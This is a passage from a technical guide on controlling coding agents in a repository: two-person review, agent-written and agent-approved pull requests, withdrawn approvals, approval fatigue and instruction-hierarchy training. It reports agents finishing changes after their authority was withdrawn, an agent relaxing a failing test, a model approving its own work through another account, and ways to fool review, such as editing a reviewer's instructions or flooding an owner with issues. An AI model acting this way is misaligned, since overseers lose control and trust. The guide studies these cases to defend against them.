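Ana can get the benefits of both methods by letting the model add protection but never remove it. A patch that touches a listed file would go to an owner regardless of what the model concluded. The model would read every other patch and could send it to an owner too. Someone who fooled the model could avoid this extra check, but an edit to `package.json` would still go to an owner because the file is on the list. The drawback is that the model couldn't exempt a harmless edit to a protected file from review, so Ana would have to write those exceptions herself.

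## Requiring approval from a second person

A CODEOWNERS file can require an owner to approve changes to the login code, but one owner's approval is enough. That owner might be careless or dishonest, or might have lost control of their account. Many organizations therefore require two people to agree to changes that could do serious harm. Ordinary code review counts the author as one of the two, which complicates the rule when the author is a coding agent rather than a person.

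### From missile keys to code review

The officers who launch a Minuteman missile turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) made requiring two keys a principle of computer security, called separation of privilege, and credited R. Needham with noticing its relevance to computers in 1973. It explains that different people, organizations or programs can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock (quoted in Shostack + Friends, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005).

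Google calls its version of this requirement multi-party authorization. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, treats mandatory code review as one form of it, because nobody can submit a change alone. Even engineers who own the code need another engineer's approval, according to a guide to Google's code reviews on the website Abseil. In 2024 Google described software that checks before deployment that people have reviewed and approved the code.

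Google put key ideas from that system into SLSA, a public specification for protecting software from tampering. Its source track has four levels, which describe how carefully a project controls its code. SLSA (2025) reported a proposal in April to add two-party review to the draft as Level 4. At that level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Someone like Cleo may propose or review a change, but her approval doesn't count.

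### What a second person protects against

A second person may notice a mistake the first one missed. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, adds that requiring a colleague's approval discourages employees from making harmful changes. An attacker who has taken over one account must either take over another or disguise the change well enough to pass review. The approvals also leave a record for anyone who later investigates.

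Spradlin and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't protect against collusion between the two people, or against an attacker who controls both their accounts. A trusted insider acting alone can also get a colleague to approve a well-disguised change. Two careless reviewers may be little better than one, especially if each assumes the other has read the code.

Reviewers may also feel unable to refuse. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who hesitates to reject a suspicious request from a manager. They advise organizations to make sure people can say no before building a system that depends on it. In a small shop like Ana's, Ben may approve her change because she is in charge, whatever he thinks of the code. One remedy is to have someone else audit some of the approvals.

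Two reviewers can share a weakness. At a large company, everyone may use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into others. Ana and Ben also share a weakness if they both rely on the agent's summary of its own pull request. One misleading sentence in the summary could lead both to approve the change, so each should read the changed code.

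Waiting for a second approval takes time, and Barrett and colleagues recommend stricter controls only where the risk is greater. So Ana might require a second person only for changes to `src/auth/` and `.github/`. GitHub can enforce this by file path. One example in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) requires two reviews from a security team for any change to authentication files.

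### Counting people when an agent writes the code

Suppose Ana requires two people to agree to any change to the login period. The agent writes the code in every case below.

| Who asks | Who approves | Owners who agreed | Meets the two-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | Ben | 1 | No |
| Cleo | Ben and Ana | 2 | Yes |
| Ana | Ana | 1 | No |
| Ana | Ben | 2 | Yes, if Ana has read the final code |
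| Ana | A second agent | 1 | No |
| Cleo | A second agent | 0 | No |

When Cleo requests a change and Ben approves it, Ben is the only person with authority who has agreed to it. His review protects the shop from a bad request and from the agent's mistakes, which is enough for an ordinary change. It doesn't protect the shop from Ben, who could file the issue from another account and then approve the result. If Ana adopts Cleo's request before Ben approves the code, two owners have agreed to the change, just as if Ana had requested it.

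When Ana asks the agent for a change and then approves it, only one person is involved. That would be obvious if she had written the code herself, but because the agent is listed as the author, her approval looks like an independent review. A project's two-person rule could stop working this way without anyone changing a setting.

The case where Ana asks for a change and Ben approves it is more debatable. Ana has agreed to the idea and Ben to the code, but Ana may not know what the code does, as a human author normally would. On a strict reading of SLSA's requirement, the agent uploaded the change, so two people must review it. On a looser reading, Ana counts as the uploader because the agent worked for her, so the change needs no more reviewers than it would in ordinary code review. The looser reading is reasonable if Ana reads the final version, because otherwise only Ben knows what they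 have both agreed to.

GitHub's rule for Copilot is close to the looser reading. According to GitHub, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request can still approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the number the repository requires. Ana should approve it anyway, because her approval records that she has read the code.

The rule has an effect only if the repository requires approvals, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. If Ana requires one approval and asks Copilot for a change, somebody else has to approve it because her own approval doesn't count, so two people are involved. But her own agent also starts work on Cleo's issues without being asked, and the same setting then lets a change merge after one person approves it. To involve two people in both cases, she has to require two approvals for the files that matter. She should also test whether GitHub discounts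 the asker's approval for agents other than Copilot.

Requiring two approvals can block changes in a small team. If Ana and Ben are the only people who may approve login changes and Ana asks Copilot to make one, only Ben's approval counts, so the change can't merge. Ana could add a third reviewer, or she could require only one approval for Copilot's work and read the code herself.

Ana also needs a way to act when the login page is broken and Ben is unreachable. Google has a "breakglass mechanism" that lets someone bypass the normal controls in an emergency and records that they did. Teammates usually review each use afterwards because they know the work well enough to notice an unusual one. Ana could merge the repair with her admin rights and have Ben review it when he returns.

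### When the second reviewer is an agent

Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code review submit approvals that count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can choose the file paths for which these approvals count.

A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. It is unclear from GitHub's announcements whether Copilot's approval can count on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, Ana could ask Copilot for a login change, let Copilot approve it and merge it without involving anyone else, even though her own approval wouldn't count. She should test this case before turning the option on.

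There are good reasons to have an agent review code. It can read every line of a long change at any hour, faces no pressure to please a manager, and may catch mistakes that a hurried person would miss. Saltzer and Schroeder also allowed a program to hold one of the two keys, so a non-human approver is consistent with the principle.

Requiring a second person's approval is meant to prevent a single deception from being enough to get a change accepted. If the reviewer is another agent that uses the same model, one misleading text could fool both. A model from another company would be more independent, but a person who configures both agents could still tell both what to do. In a 2026 test, a model vouched for its own contribution through another account. A project that counts approving accounts may therefore find that one person, or nobody, was behind them.

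Copilot's reviewer adds two risks. According to GitHub, it reads its instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. A pull request could therefore change both the login period and the instructions for reviewing login changes. GitHub avoids this problem for CODEOWNERS by reading that file from the base branch. Copilot's reviewer also skips dependency files such as `package.json`, so its approval is not evidence that a new library is safe. Ana should exclude the instruction files, the dependency files and `src/auth/` from the paths that Copilot may approve.

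SLSA's definition of a trusted person excludes agents. A project may give a "trusted robot" a standing exception to the two-party requirement. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates libraries, and bots that move code between repositories. The exception means that certain changes don't need two people, not that the robot counts as one of them. SLSA also requires that nobody acting alone be able to influence such a robot's identity or code. A coding agent would have trouble meeting the intent of that condition if one engineer can rewrite its instructions or a stranger can determine what it builds by filing an issue.

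### Approving a run and approving a merge

By default, GitHub requires someone to approve Copilot's changes before CI runs on them. This approval is separate from the approval to merge, and administrators have been able to skip the CI approval since March 2026. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that the default treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, but makes developers wait to learn whether the tests pass.

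A person approving a run has to consider what the code could do with CI's secrets and permissions, while a person approving a merge has to consider whether the project should adopt the change. Ana might let the tests run on a new date library to help her decide whether she wants it. She might also like a proposed workflow edit but refuse to run it until she has checked which secrets it can reach.

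Requiring two people to approve a merge therefore doesn't ensure that two people approve a run. GitHub addresses its instructions for approving a run to the person Copilot has asked for a review, who is often the person who requested the work. The rule that discounts the requester's approval applies to merging. Ana could apparently ask Copilot for a workflow edit and start the run herself before Ben had seen anything.

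If CI has credentials for the production server, Ben should check the run whenever Ana has asked for a change to workflows or the scripts they call. If CI has no secrets and can only read the repository, Ana can reasonably skip approval for runs and still require two people for merges.

### Approving the final version

SLSA requires approvals to cover the final revision, so reviewers have to look again if anyone changes the code after they approve it. This matters with agents because a single comment can lead to more edits than the reviewer requested. Suppose Ben approves the 30-day login and then asks the agent to rename a variable. The agent renames it and also relaxes a test that had begun to fail. Ben approved the code before these edits, so he has not reviewed the relaxed test.

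GitHub withdraws Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits. Ana should check that her branch rules do the same for people's approvals. SLSA also ties each approval to a particular context, such as one branch of one repository. If Ben approves a change for an experimental branch, moving it to the main branch normally requires another review.

A reviewer can become an author of the change under review. GitHub lets people push their own commits to Copilot's branch or request further edits by mentioning Copilot in a comment. If Ana asked for a 30-day login and Ben told Copilot to make it 90 days before approving it, Ben would be approving his own idea. His approval would still count under GitHub's rule as worded, which discounts only the approval of the person who asked for the pull request, in this case Ana. She would need to review the 90-day version for two people to have agreed to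 it.

### Files behind the approved file

An approved file's effect can change even if nobody edits the file. Suppose Ben approves a version of `session.ts` that reads the login period from a separate settings file, where it is set to 30 days. Someone later changes the setting to 365. The code Ben approved hasn't changed, but customers now stay logged in for a year.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this kind of change happens. He chose 20 public repositories in which a workflow, policy or similar file relied on other files. In each, he traced the references by hand to identify the "authority set", which is every repository file that the run was configured to read and that affected its result. He then examined up to 500 earlier commits per repository, 5,251 in total.

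Of the 542 commits that changed a file in the authority set, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All of them were ordinary development work. One repository contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. The figures show that checking only the approved file misses many relevant changes where this structure exists. Hossen selected repositories that had the structure, so the figures don't measure how common it is elsewhere.

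Hossen also showed the consequences on local copies of two of the repositories. In one, an edit to a file that an approved deployment workflow relied on gave the deployed software permission to write to a storage bucket. In the other, a one-line edit reduced the number of required approvers for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both edits, but a check on the whole authority set rejected them.

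The simplest remedy is to approve a commit, which records the exact contents of every file in the repository, and run only that commit. This doesn't work for a standing permission, such as letting an agent run a deployment command whenever it needs to, because the next commit would end the permission. Hossen would tie a standing permission to the authority set instead. Software computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any file in the set changes, and requests new approval when the digest no longer matches. In his sample, an owner would have had to approve again after about one commit in ten.

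The difficulty is listing the right files. Hossen gave Codex CLI and Claude Code, running models since replaced by newer ones, four approval tasks in which they could name a set of files. In 62 runs, they computed the digest correctly 61 times and covered all the relevant files in their workspace 59 times. But 16 runs on one deployment produced five different sets. Two of those runs left out all 42 files that described what to deploy, and their records looked as sound as the others. Hossen therefore recommends taking the list from the deployment tool or a reviewed file in the repository, and treating the agent's list as a suggestion.

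### Approvals that lapse before the change

An owner can also withdraw an approval while the agent is still working. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that software should check authority at the moment a change takes effect. At that moment there must be one approval for which all of these hold:

- The owner hasn't withdrawn it.
- The facts it depended on, such as the version of the code, are still current.
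- Any steps it required, such as a test, are complete.
- It covers exactly the change that is about to happen.
- The run or branch carrying out the change is still allowed to proceed.

Software should check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose Ana approved version 7 of a login change and her approval still stands, while Ben approved version 8 and then withdrew his approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval stands and whether any approval names version 8, both checks pass, even though nobody currently approves version 8. Jha found a similar flaw in Claude Code Action, which took the permission from one event and the cutoff time from another.

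Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about failures of this kind, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the agent did something the approval did not cover, such as running an approved command with different arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script, and the product still accepted the approval.

He also tested whether agents would notice that their authority had ended. Five models carried out 18 tasks that made lasting changes to simulated services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the service's owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a notice or had a tool for checking the current status. These are the runs in which agents completed the task without authority,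 when the service itself didn't check:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter blocked some runs. In many of the 36 cases without a signal, the agent had no way to detect the change and can't be blamed for missing it. But in 14 of them, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, and most models still went ahead in more than half of those 14. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because the model checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12. The results support telling agents promptly when an approval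 ends, rather than expecting them to check.

In a coding experiment, agents fixed bugs in a real Python library and then published their code, but the owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish to production. When the publishing service checked only that the code and its target were unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production without permission in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the permission, none of them did. In 11 of those 12 runs, they published instead to a test area, which the owner had separately authorized and the instructions had named as an alternative. Each model had only four runs per condition, and the two weaker models in the experiment rarely finished the task.

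The check added less than a millisecond on average, so speed is no reason to leave it out. It is harder to apply when one service records the approval and another makes the change. If Ben approves a release on GitHub and then withdraws his approval, the separate system that deploys it may not receive the update. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a permission that works once, for one exact change, and soon expires. If Ben withdraws his approval after the permission is issued, the change could still go through, so Ana has to choose an expiry time short enough to limit that risk but long enough for the deployment to finish.

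## Answering a request that includes a protected change

Many requests mix ordinary and protected changes, because people who report a problem often also suggest a fix. Cleo may ask for the right date on her receipt and say that the shop needs a new library to fix it. The agent can correct the date, but an owner has to decide whether to add the library.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | When it fits |
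|---|---|
| Find a way that avoids the protected change | An ordinary change would meet the requester's need about as well |
| Do the ordinary part and leave the rest | The ordinary part works and is worth merging by itself |
| Draft the protected part separately for an owner | The owner needs to see the code to decide, and the draft can't do harm before review |
| Ask before writing anything | The owner has to settle a question of policy, or the draft would take a lot of work |
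| Decline | An owner has already ruled the change out |

The agent should first look for an alternative that needs only ordinary changes, since it may then have nothing to ask about. If there isn't one, it can often combine responses, for example by fixing the ordinary part and asking about the rest.

Splitting a request goes wrong when the parts depend on each other. Suppose Cleo asks for a "Stay logged in for 30 days" box on the checkout page. Adding the box is an ordinary edit, but without the change to `session.ts` the box would do nothing and would mislead customers who ticked it. The agent should make neither change until Ben decides.

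Whether the agent should draft the change or ask first depends on what the owner needs to know. A draft of a library upgrade can show Ana how much of the shop's code would have to change. Ben would learn almost nothing from a draft of the 30-day login, because he already knows the code is easy to write. He has to decide whether customers should stay logged in that long.

The agent should rarely decline, because by refusing it also decides for the owner. If it turns down Cleo's request for a longer login, Ben may never hear of an idea he would have liked. Unless an owner has already said no, the agent should pass her request on and tell her that it can't make the change itself.

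### Whether an agent may draft anything

There is a good case for letting an agent draft any change. A branch doesn't affect customers until someone merges it, so the owner's authorization matters at the merge. Anyone who can read a public repository can already propose a change to its login code from a fork, and people don't generally consider that an abuse. A draft can also show the owner how large a change is.

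This argument depends on a draft having no effect before the merge, which isn't true if CI runs the draft with access to secrets. GitHub says an admin can now set rules that let a contributor push code without being able to run CI. If Ana applied such a rule to her agent, the case for letting it draft freely would be much stronger.

The argument also depends on reviewers catching changes the owner would not have authorized. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that pull requests co-authored by AI merged faster than those written by people alone and received fewer comments and reviews. Some of them may have been easier to review, but an owner can't count on reviewers to examine a protected change more closely just because an agent wrote it.

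People may also be more likely to approve a change once the patch is finished. When Ben sees working code for a 30-day login, he may check whether the code is correct and forget to ask whether the shop wants it. The evidence for this is indirect. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points along the way to confirming it all at the end, but that preference doesn't show that people approve worse changes when the work is complete.

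Knowing where the draft will be resolves much of the disagreement. A draft in the agent's own temporary copy affects nobody, so the agent can write one whenever it would help an owner decide. It should push the draft only if CI won't run it, or will run it without secrets. Some libraries run a script during installation, so even in a temporary copy, the agent should install a new library only on a machine that holds no secrets.

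Current products draw the line in different places:

| Tool and setting | What the agent may do by itself | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Read files | Most edits and commands |
| Claude Code, plan mode | Read files and propose a plan | Edits, until the person approves the plan |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Edit files and run commands that pass an automated check | Some of the actions that the check blocks |
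| Copilot cloud agent | Edit files and push to its own branch | CI runs and merging |
| Agentic Workflows | Open a draft pull request for unprotected files | Protected files and merging |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in manual and plan modes, the agent needs permission to write the change. GitHub's two products let the agent write the change first and try to stop the draft from running. For example, GitHub says that pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't trigger CI by default.

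Anthropic has moved toward free drafting. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, while Enterprise sessions still start in Manual. These modes are mainly for developers who work alongside the agent and can see what it writes. Nobody is watching when an agent answers Cleo's issue overnight, so the limits on what its draft can do matter more.

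### The CI instruction in OpenAI's Codex repository

OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in a public repository, `openai/codex`, which includes instructions for agents that work on the code. One of these covers CI changes and is in the directory `.codex/skills/pushing-ci-changes`, according to OpenAI. The repository blocks everyone from uploading changes to its CI configuration unless they hold a temporary role. OpenAI's *pushing-ci-changes* (2026) gives the agent this procedure:

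1. Try to push the change even if the push will probably fail, because the user's account may already have approval.
2. If the repository rejects the push, give the user a link to the internal page about workflow approvals.
3. Ask the user to request approval there and to return control once GitHub has registered it.

The file also tells the agent that it can't get any further by requesting an exemption itself. A person has to make the request.

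Under this procedure, the agent may write a CI change in its own copy but can't push it, so the repository's CI never runs the change without approval. Ordinary software enforces the block, so the instruction only has to explain what to do next. Without that explanation, an agent whose push fails may look for a way around the block.

Ana shouldn't copy the first step unless her repository has a similar block. Without one, the trial push would succeed, and CI might run the new workflow before she had seen it. The role also belongs to an account, so a user who still holds it from an earlier task could push a different CI change without anyone deciding whether to allow it. The procedure also assumes the agent's user is entitled to ask for the role. Cleo isn't, so an agent working on her issue should go to Ana.

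### A mixed request worked in full

Suppose Cleo files this issue, number 41:

> Receipts for evening orders show the next day's date. You need version 3 of the date library to fix it. Please also switch off the receipt-date check, which is failing anyway.

The agent first tests her claim. It finds that `src/receipt.ts` prints dates in UTC (the international reference time) instead of the shop's time zone, so an order placed at 9 p.m. in New York gets the next day's date. The installed library, version 2.4.1, can already convert between time zones, and changing one line corrects the receipts. The check was failing because of the same fault, and it passes after the fix.

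Cleo is partly right about the library. Version 2.4.1 has a bug that gives the previous day's date to orders placed in the first hour of the day the clocks go back. Version 3.0.0 fixes it.

| Part of the request | Files | Class | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the receipt date | `src/receipt.ts` and its test | Ordinary | Open a pull request |
| Upgrade the date library | `package.json`, `package-lock.json` | Protected | Ask Ana before writing it |
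| Switch off the check | `.github/workflows/test.yml` | Protected | Leave the check on, since it now passes |

The agent doesn't draft the upgrade, because the benefit is small enough that Ana can probably decide without seeing code. It replies to Cleo on the issue:

> Thank you for reporting this. Receipts for evening orders did show the wrong date because the shop was using UTC instead of its own time zone. I've opened pull request 42 to correct it, and a maintainer will review it. This fix works with the current date library. Version 3 of the library would also correct a rarer error, but an owner has to approve new library versions, so I've asked Ana. I left the receipt-date check on because it was detecting this fault, and it passes with the fix.

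In its reply, the agent tells Cleo what will happen to each thing she asked for. It doesn't suggest she was wrong to ask or promise that Ana will agree.

The agent's note to Ana goes in a separate issue:

> Should the shop upgrade its date library from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0? Cleo, who has no write access, asked for this in issue 41, and no owner has approved it. The upgrade would change `package.json` and `package-lock.json`, and other code may need changes too because this is a major version. The shop would run new outside code, and receipts would show the right date for orders placed in one particular hour each year. You could instead keep 2.4.1, because pull request 42 corrects all other receipts without the upgrade. I haven't installed or written the upgrade, and the library will stay as it is unless you approve the change. Cleo also asked to switch off the receipt-date check in `.github/workflows/test.yml`.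 I left it on, and it passes with the fix in pull request 42.

Ana can answer this without opening a file. The note describes the change's effect on the shop because a technical description can hide what a person is agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of its 290 reports to approval prompts that showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A note that said only "Bump date library to 3.0.0?" would likewise leave out what the change would do to the shop.

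If Ana says no, the agent needs to know how much she has rejected. She may object to version 3.0.0 because it is new, or she may not want any library change for such a small benefit. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. If Ana's answer is only "no", the agent should not change the library or propose version 3.0.1 instead.

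A separate issue also keeps the library question open after the date fix merges. When an issue starts a run, Agentic Workflows by default adds a line to the pull request that closes the issue when the pull request merges. If the library question were only in a comment on issue 41, merging the date fix would close that issue before Ana had answered. She can turn this off with `auto-close-issue: false`.

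Suppose instead that Cleo had been right and only the new library could correct her receipt. The agent would then have no ordinary part of the request to finish, but it could still confirm the fault and tell Ana how many orders it affects. That would help her decide how soon to deal with the upgrade.

### How closely people read what they approve

Asking Ana protects the shop only if she reads the question. People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which has the largest recent figures, reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most were probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless.

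Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not risking their own files, so people guarding their own projects might do better. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check its default. Even so, the decline within sessions is a reason to ask Ana few questions. The result for the automated check applies to clearly dangerous commands, and a 30-day login is not clearly dangerous. The permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested did much worse when the limits were unstated.

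In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning Ana about the risks may not be enough.

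Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is more likely to contain something worth changing, which may explain part of the difference. But a plan also sets out the whole approach while the user can still change it. The note to Ana does the same, and she can make one decision instead of separately approving the library installation, the edit to `package.json` and the test run.

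The agent also shouldn't treat past approvals as a standing rule. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If Ana has approved ten library upgrades in a row, she may trust the agent's choices, or she may have stopped reading what she approves. Only Ana knows which, so the agent could ask her once whether she wants to permit minor upgrades in advance.

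### When to ask

An interruption is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If *p* is the chance that the owner would object to the change, *H* is the harm if the agent made it anyway, and *C* is the cost of interrupting the owner, the agent should ask when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

In this invented example, Ana's agent receives 100 requests a month, 15 of which include a protected change, and each question takes five minutes of her time.

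| | Ordinary change | Protected change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana would object | 2% | 40% |
| Harm if she would have objected | 20 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Expected harm without asking | 0.4 minutes | 120 minutes |

Asking about a change takes five minutes. On average, it saves two hours if the change is protected and less than half a minute if it is ordinary. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the chance that Ana would object is above about 1 in 60 for a protected change (5 ÷ 300) or 1 in 4 for an ordinary one (5 ÷ 20).

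The monthly totals also depend on how well the agent sorts requests and how carefully Ana reads. In the table below, "with mistakes" means the agent fails to recognize two protected changes and asks about five ordinary ones. "Ana tires" means she overlooks half of the changes she would object to when the agent asks 100 times a month, and a tenth when it asks 15 or 18 times.

| Policy | Questions | Total cost if Ana reads carefully | Total cost if Ana tires |
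|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 1,834 minutes | 1,834 minutes |
| Always ask | 100 | 500 minutes | 1,417 minutes |
| Ask selectively, no mistakes | 15 | 109 minutes | 289 minutes |
| Ask selectively, with mistakes | 18 | 362 minutes | 518 minutes |

If the agent never asks, the 85 ordinary changes account for 34 minutes and the 15 protected ones for 1,800. If it asks selectively and makes no mistakes, the questions take 75 minutes and the ordinary changes still account for 34.

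Selective asking depends on how well the agent sorts protected changes from the rest. If Ana read every question carefully and the agent missed four protected changes instead of two, selective asking would take 592 minutes, compared with 500 for asking about everything. An owner who doubts the agent's sorting could reasonably have it ask more questions at first and fewer as it proves reliable. Fatigue strengthens the case for selective asking, because it raises the time that asking about everything takes to 1,417 minutes.

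An agent should not use this calculation to justify not asking about a change that is clearly protected. The agent itself would have to estimate the chance of an objection, and a confidently worded issue from a stranger could lower that estimate. The calculation is better suited to owners deciding what to protect, and to agents when the seven questions don't settle whether a change is protected. It should also include harm to customers, which a count of Ana's minutes leaves out.

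Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, ran a similar comparison on 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. The scoring deducted 50 points for letting a dangerous action through, 5 for skipping a needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm. With a reviewer who never tired, the policy that lost the fewest points asked about almost everything. Turan then simulated a reviewer who became less reliable after a certain number of questions, and the safest policy asked about only 64% to 72% of the actions. With a reviewer who could handle 25 questions well, that policy let through 42% of the dangerous actions, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action.

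Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer would tire rather than measuring it in people, so the result illustrates the danger but doesn't establish the best rate. Two-thirds of the test actions also needed approval or blocking, compared with 15% of Ana's requests, so her best rate is probably much lower.

Someone could also tire a reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. An outsider could try this on Ana by filing dozens of small issues before the malicious one, so her agent should limit how many questions one account can trigger.

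Ana can further reduce the number of questions by deciding recurring ones in advance, but only if her rules give the agent an answer instead of telling it to ask her. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks. Some set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the assigned task and still ran, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. The group with rules blocked less overreach than people who decided on each action individually.

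Ana has reason to use "allow" and "never" where she can, even though developers may be better at judging code changes than Yan's participants were at judging an agent's errands. She could allow minor security updates and forbid the agent to switch off a check at a non-owner's request. The agent would then need to ask her only about changes where her answer might vary.

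## Training agents to tell the requests apart

File lists and approval rules can stop an agent from making a protected change, but they can't make it carry out an ordinary one. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests that differed only in authorization, and the models could see what the requester had permission to do. The paper calculates that even if software had blocked every unauthorized action, the models would have handled only 63% of the pairs correctly, because they failed to carry out many authorized requests. Raising that figure requires training the model or changing its instructions.

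### How instruction-hierarchy training works

AI companies already train models to give some sources of instructions priority over others. This instruction-hierarchy training usually has four steps:

1. Write instructions from sources of different rank, such as an application's developer and its user, so that some of them conflict.
2. Work out the target response, which is what a model that ranked the sources correctly would do.
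3. Fine-tune the model to imitate the target response, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training strengthens those that score well.
4. Include lower-ranked instructions that conflict with nothing, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore them all.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long superseded. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, gave the pieces different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed. The model became much harder to attack, but it also refused some harmless requests. The researchers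 assumed that a model should ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using a tool. If an agent had learned this rule and used a tool to fetch Cleo's issues, it would do nothing she asked.

OpenAI's more recent training set, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), uses reinforcement learning. Each task has a fixed high-ranked instruction, such as "Output must be valid JSON", and a blank for a lower-ranked message. During training, a second model fills the blank with an attack, testing messages on the current version of the model in training and revising them until one works or it runs out of attempts. A short Python program then grades the response. The researchers kept the tasks simple so that a failure would reflect poor ranking of instructions rather than a hard problem. They avoided using a model as the judge because the model in training might learn to fool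 it.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the training tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as revealing a password that the developer had said was not confidential. Without these tasks, robustness rose slightly more, to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A coding agent trained only on changes it must not make would probably become too cautious in the same way.

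Training examples don't have to resemble the final job. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,544 examples built from pairs of text-processing instructions. In one, the developer asks the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the developer's message. The researchers trained two small models to prefer the response that followed the developer. On unrelated tests of resisting conflicting instructions, one model's score rose by 34.3 points and the other's by 19.4. In one of these tests, a repository's README contained an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run it, but the trained model summarized the repository and asked first.

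### Hierarchies with many levels

A repository has more sources of authority than a developer and a user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, so the model has ten pairs of levels to learn. Learning the pairs may not be enough, because results on pairs can't determine what a model does when three or more instructions conflict (*Position, Role or Label?*, 2026).

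Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested up to 12 levels of priority by attaching a number to each instruction. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of 853 tasks. The scoring was strict, since a model had to satisfy every instruction that should win. Newer models have also come out since. But accuracy generally fell as the number of levels grew. When the researchers changed the numbers slightly but kept their order, which should not matter, five of the six models tested switched between passing and failing on at least 8% of the coding tasks.

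These results are another reason to have software look up the owner and any adoption, so that the model does not have to work through a hierarchy.

### Why rank doesn't settle Cleo's requests

Guo and colleagues define a hierarchy mathematically. Start with every possible response, and go through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. If *B*ᵢ₋₁ is the set of responses still open and *C*ᵢ is the set that satisfies the next instruction, then:

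*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that leaves at least one response; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

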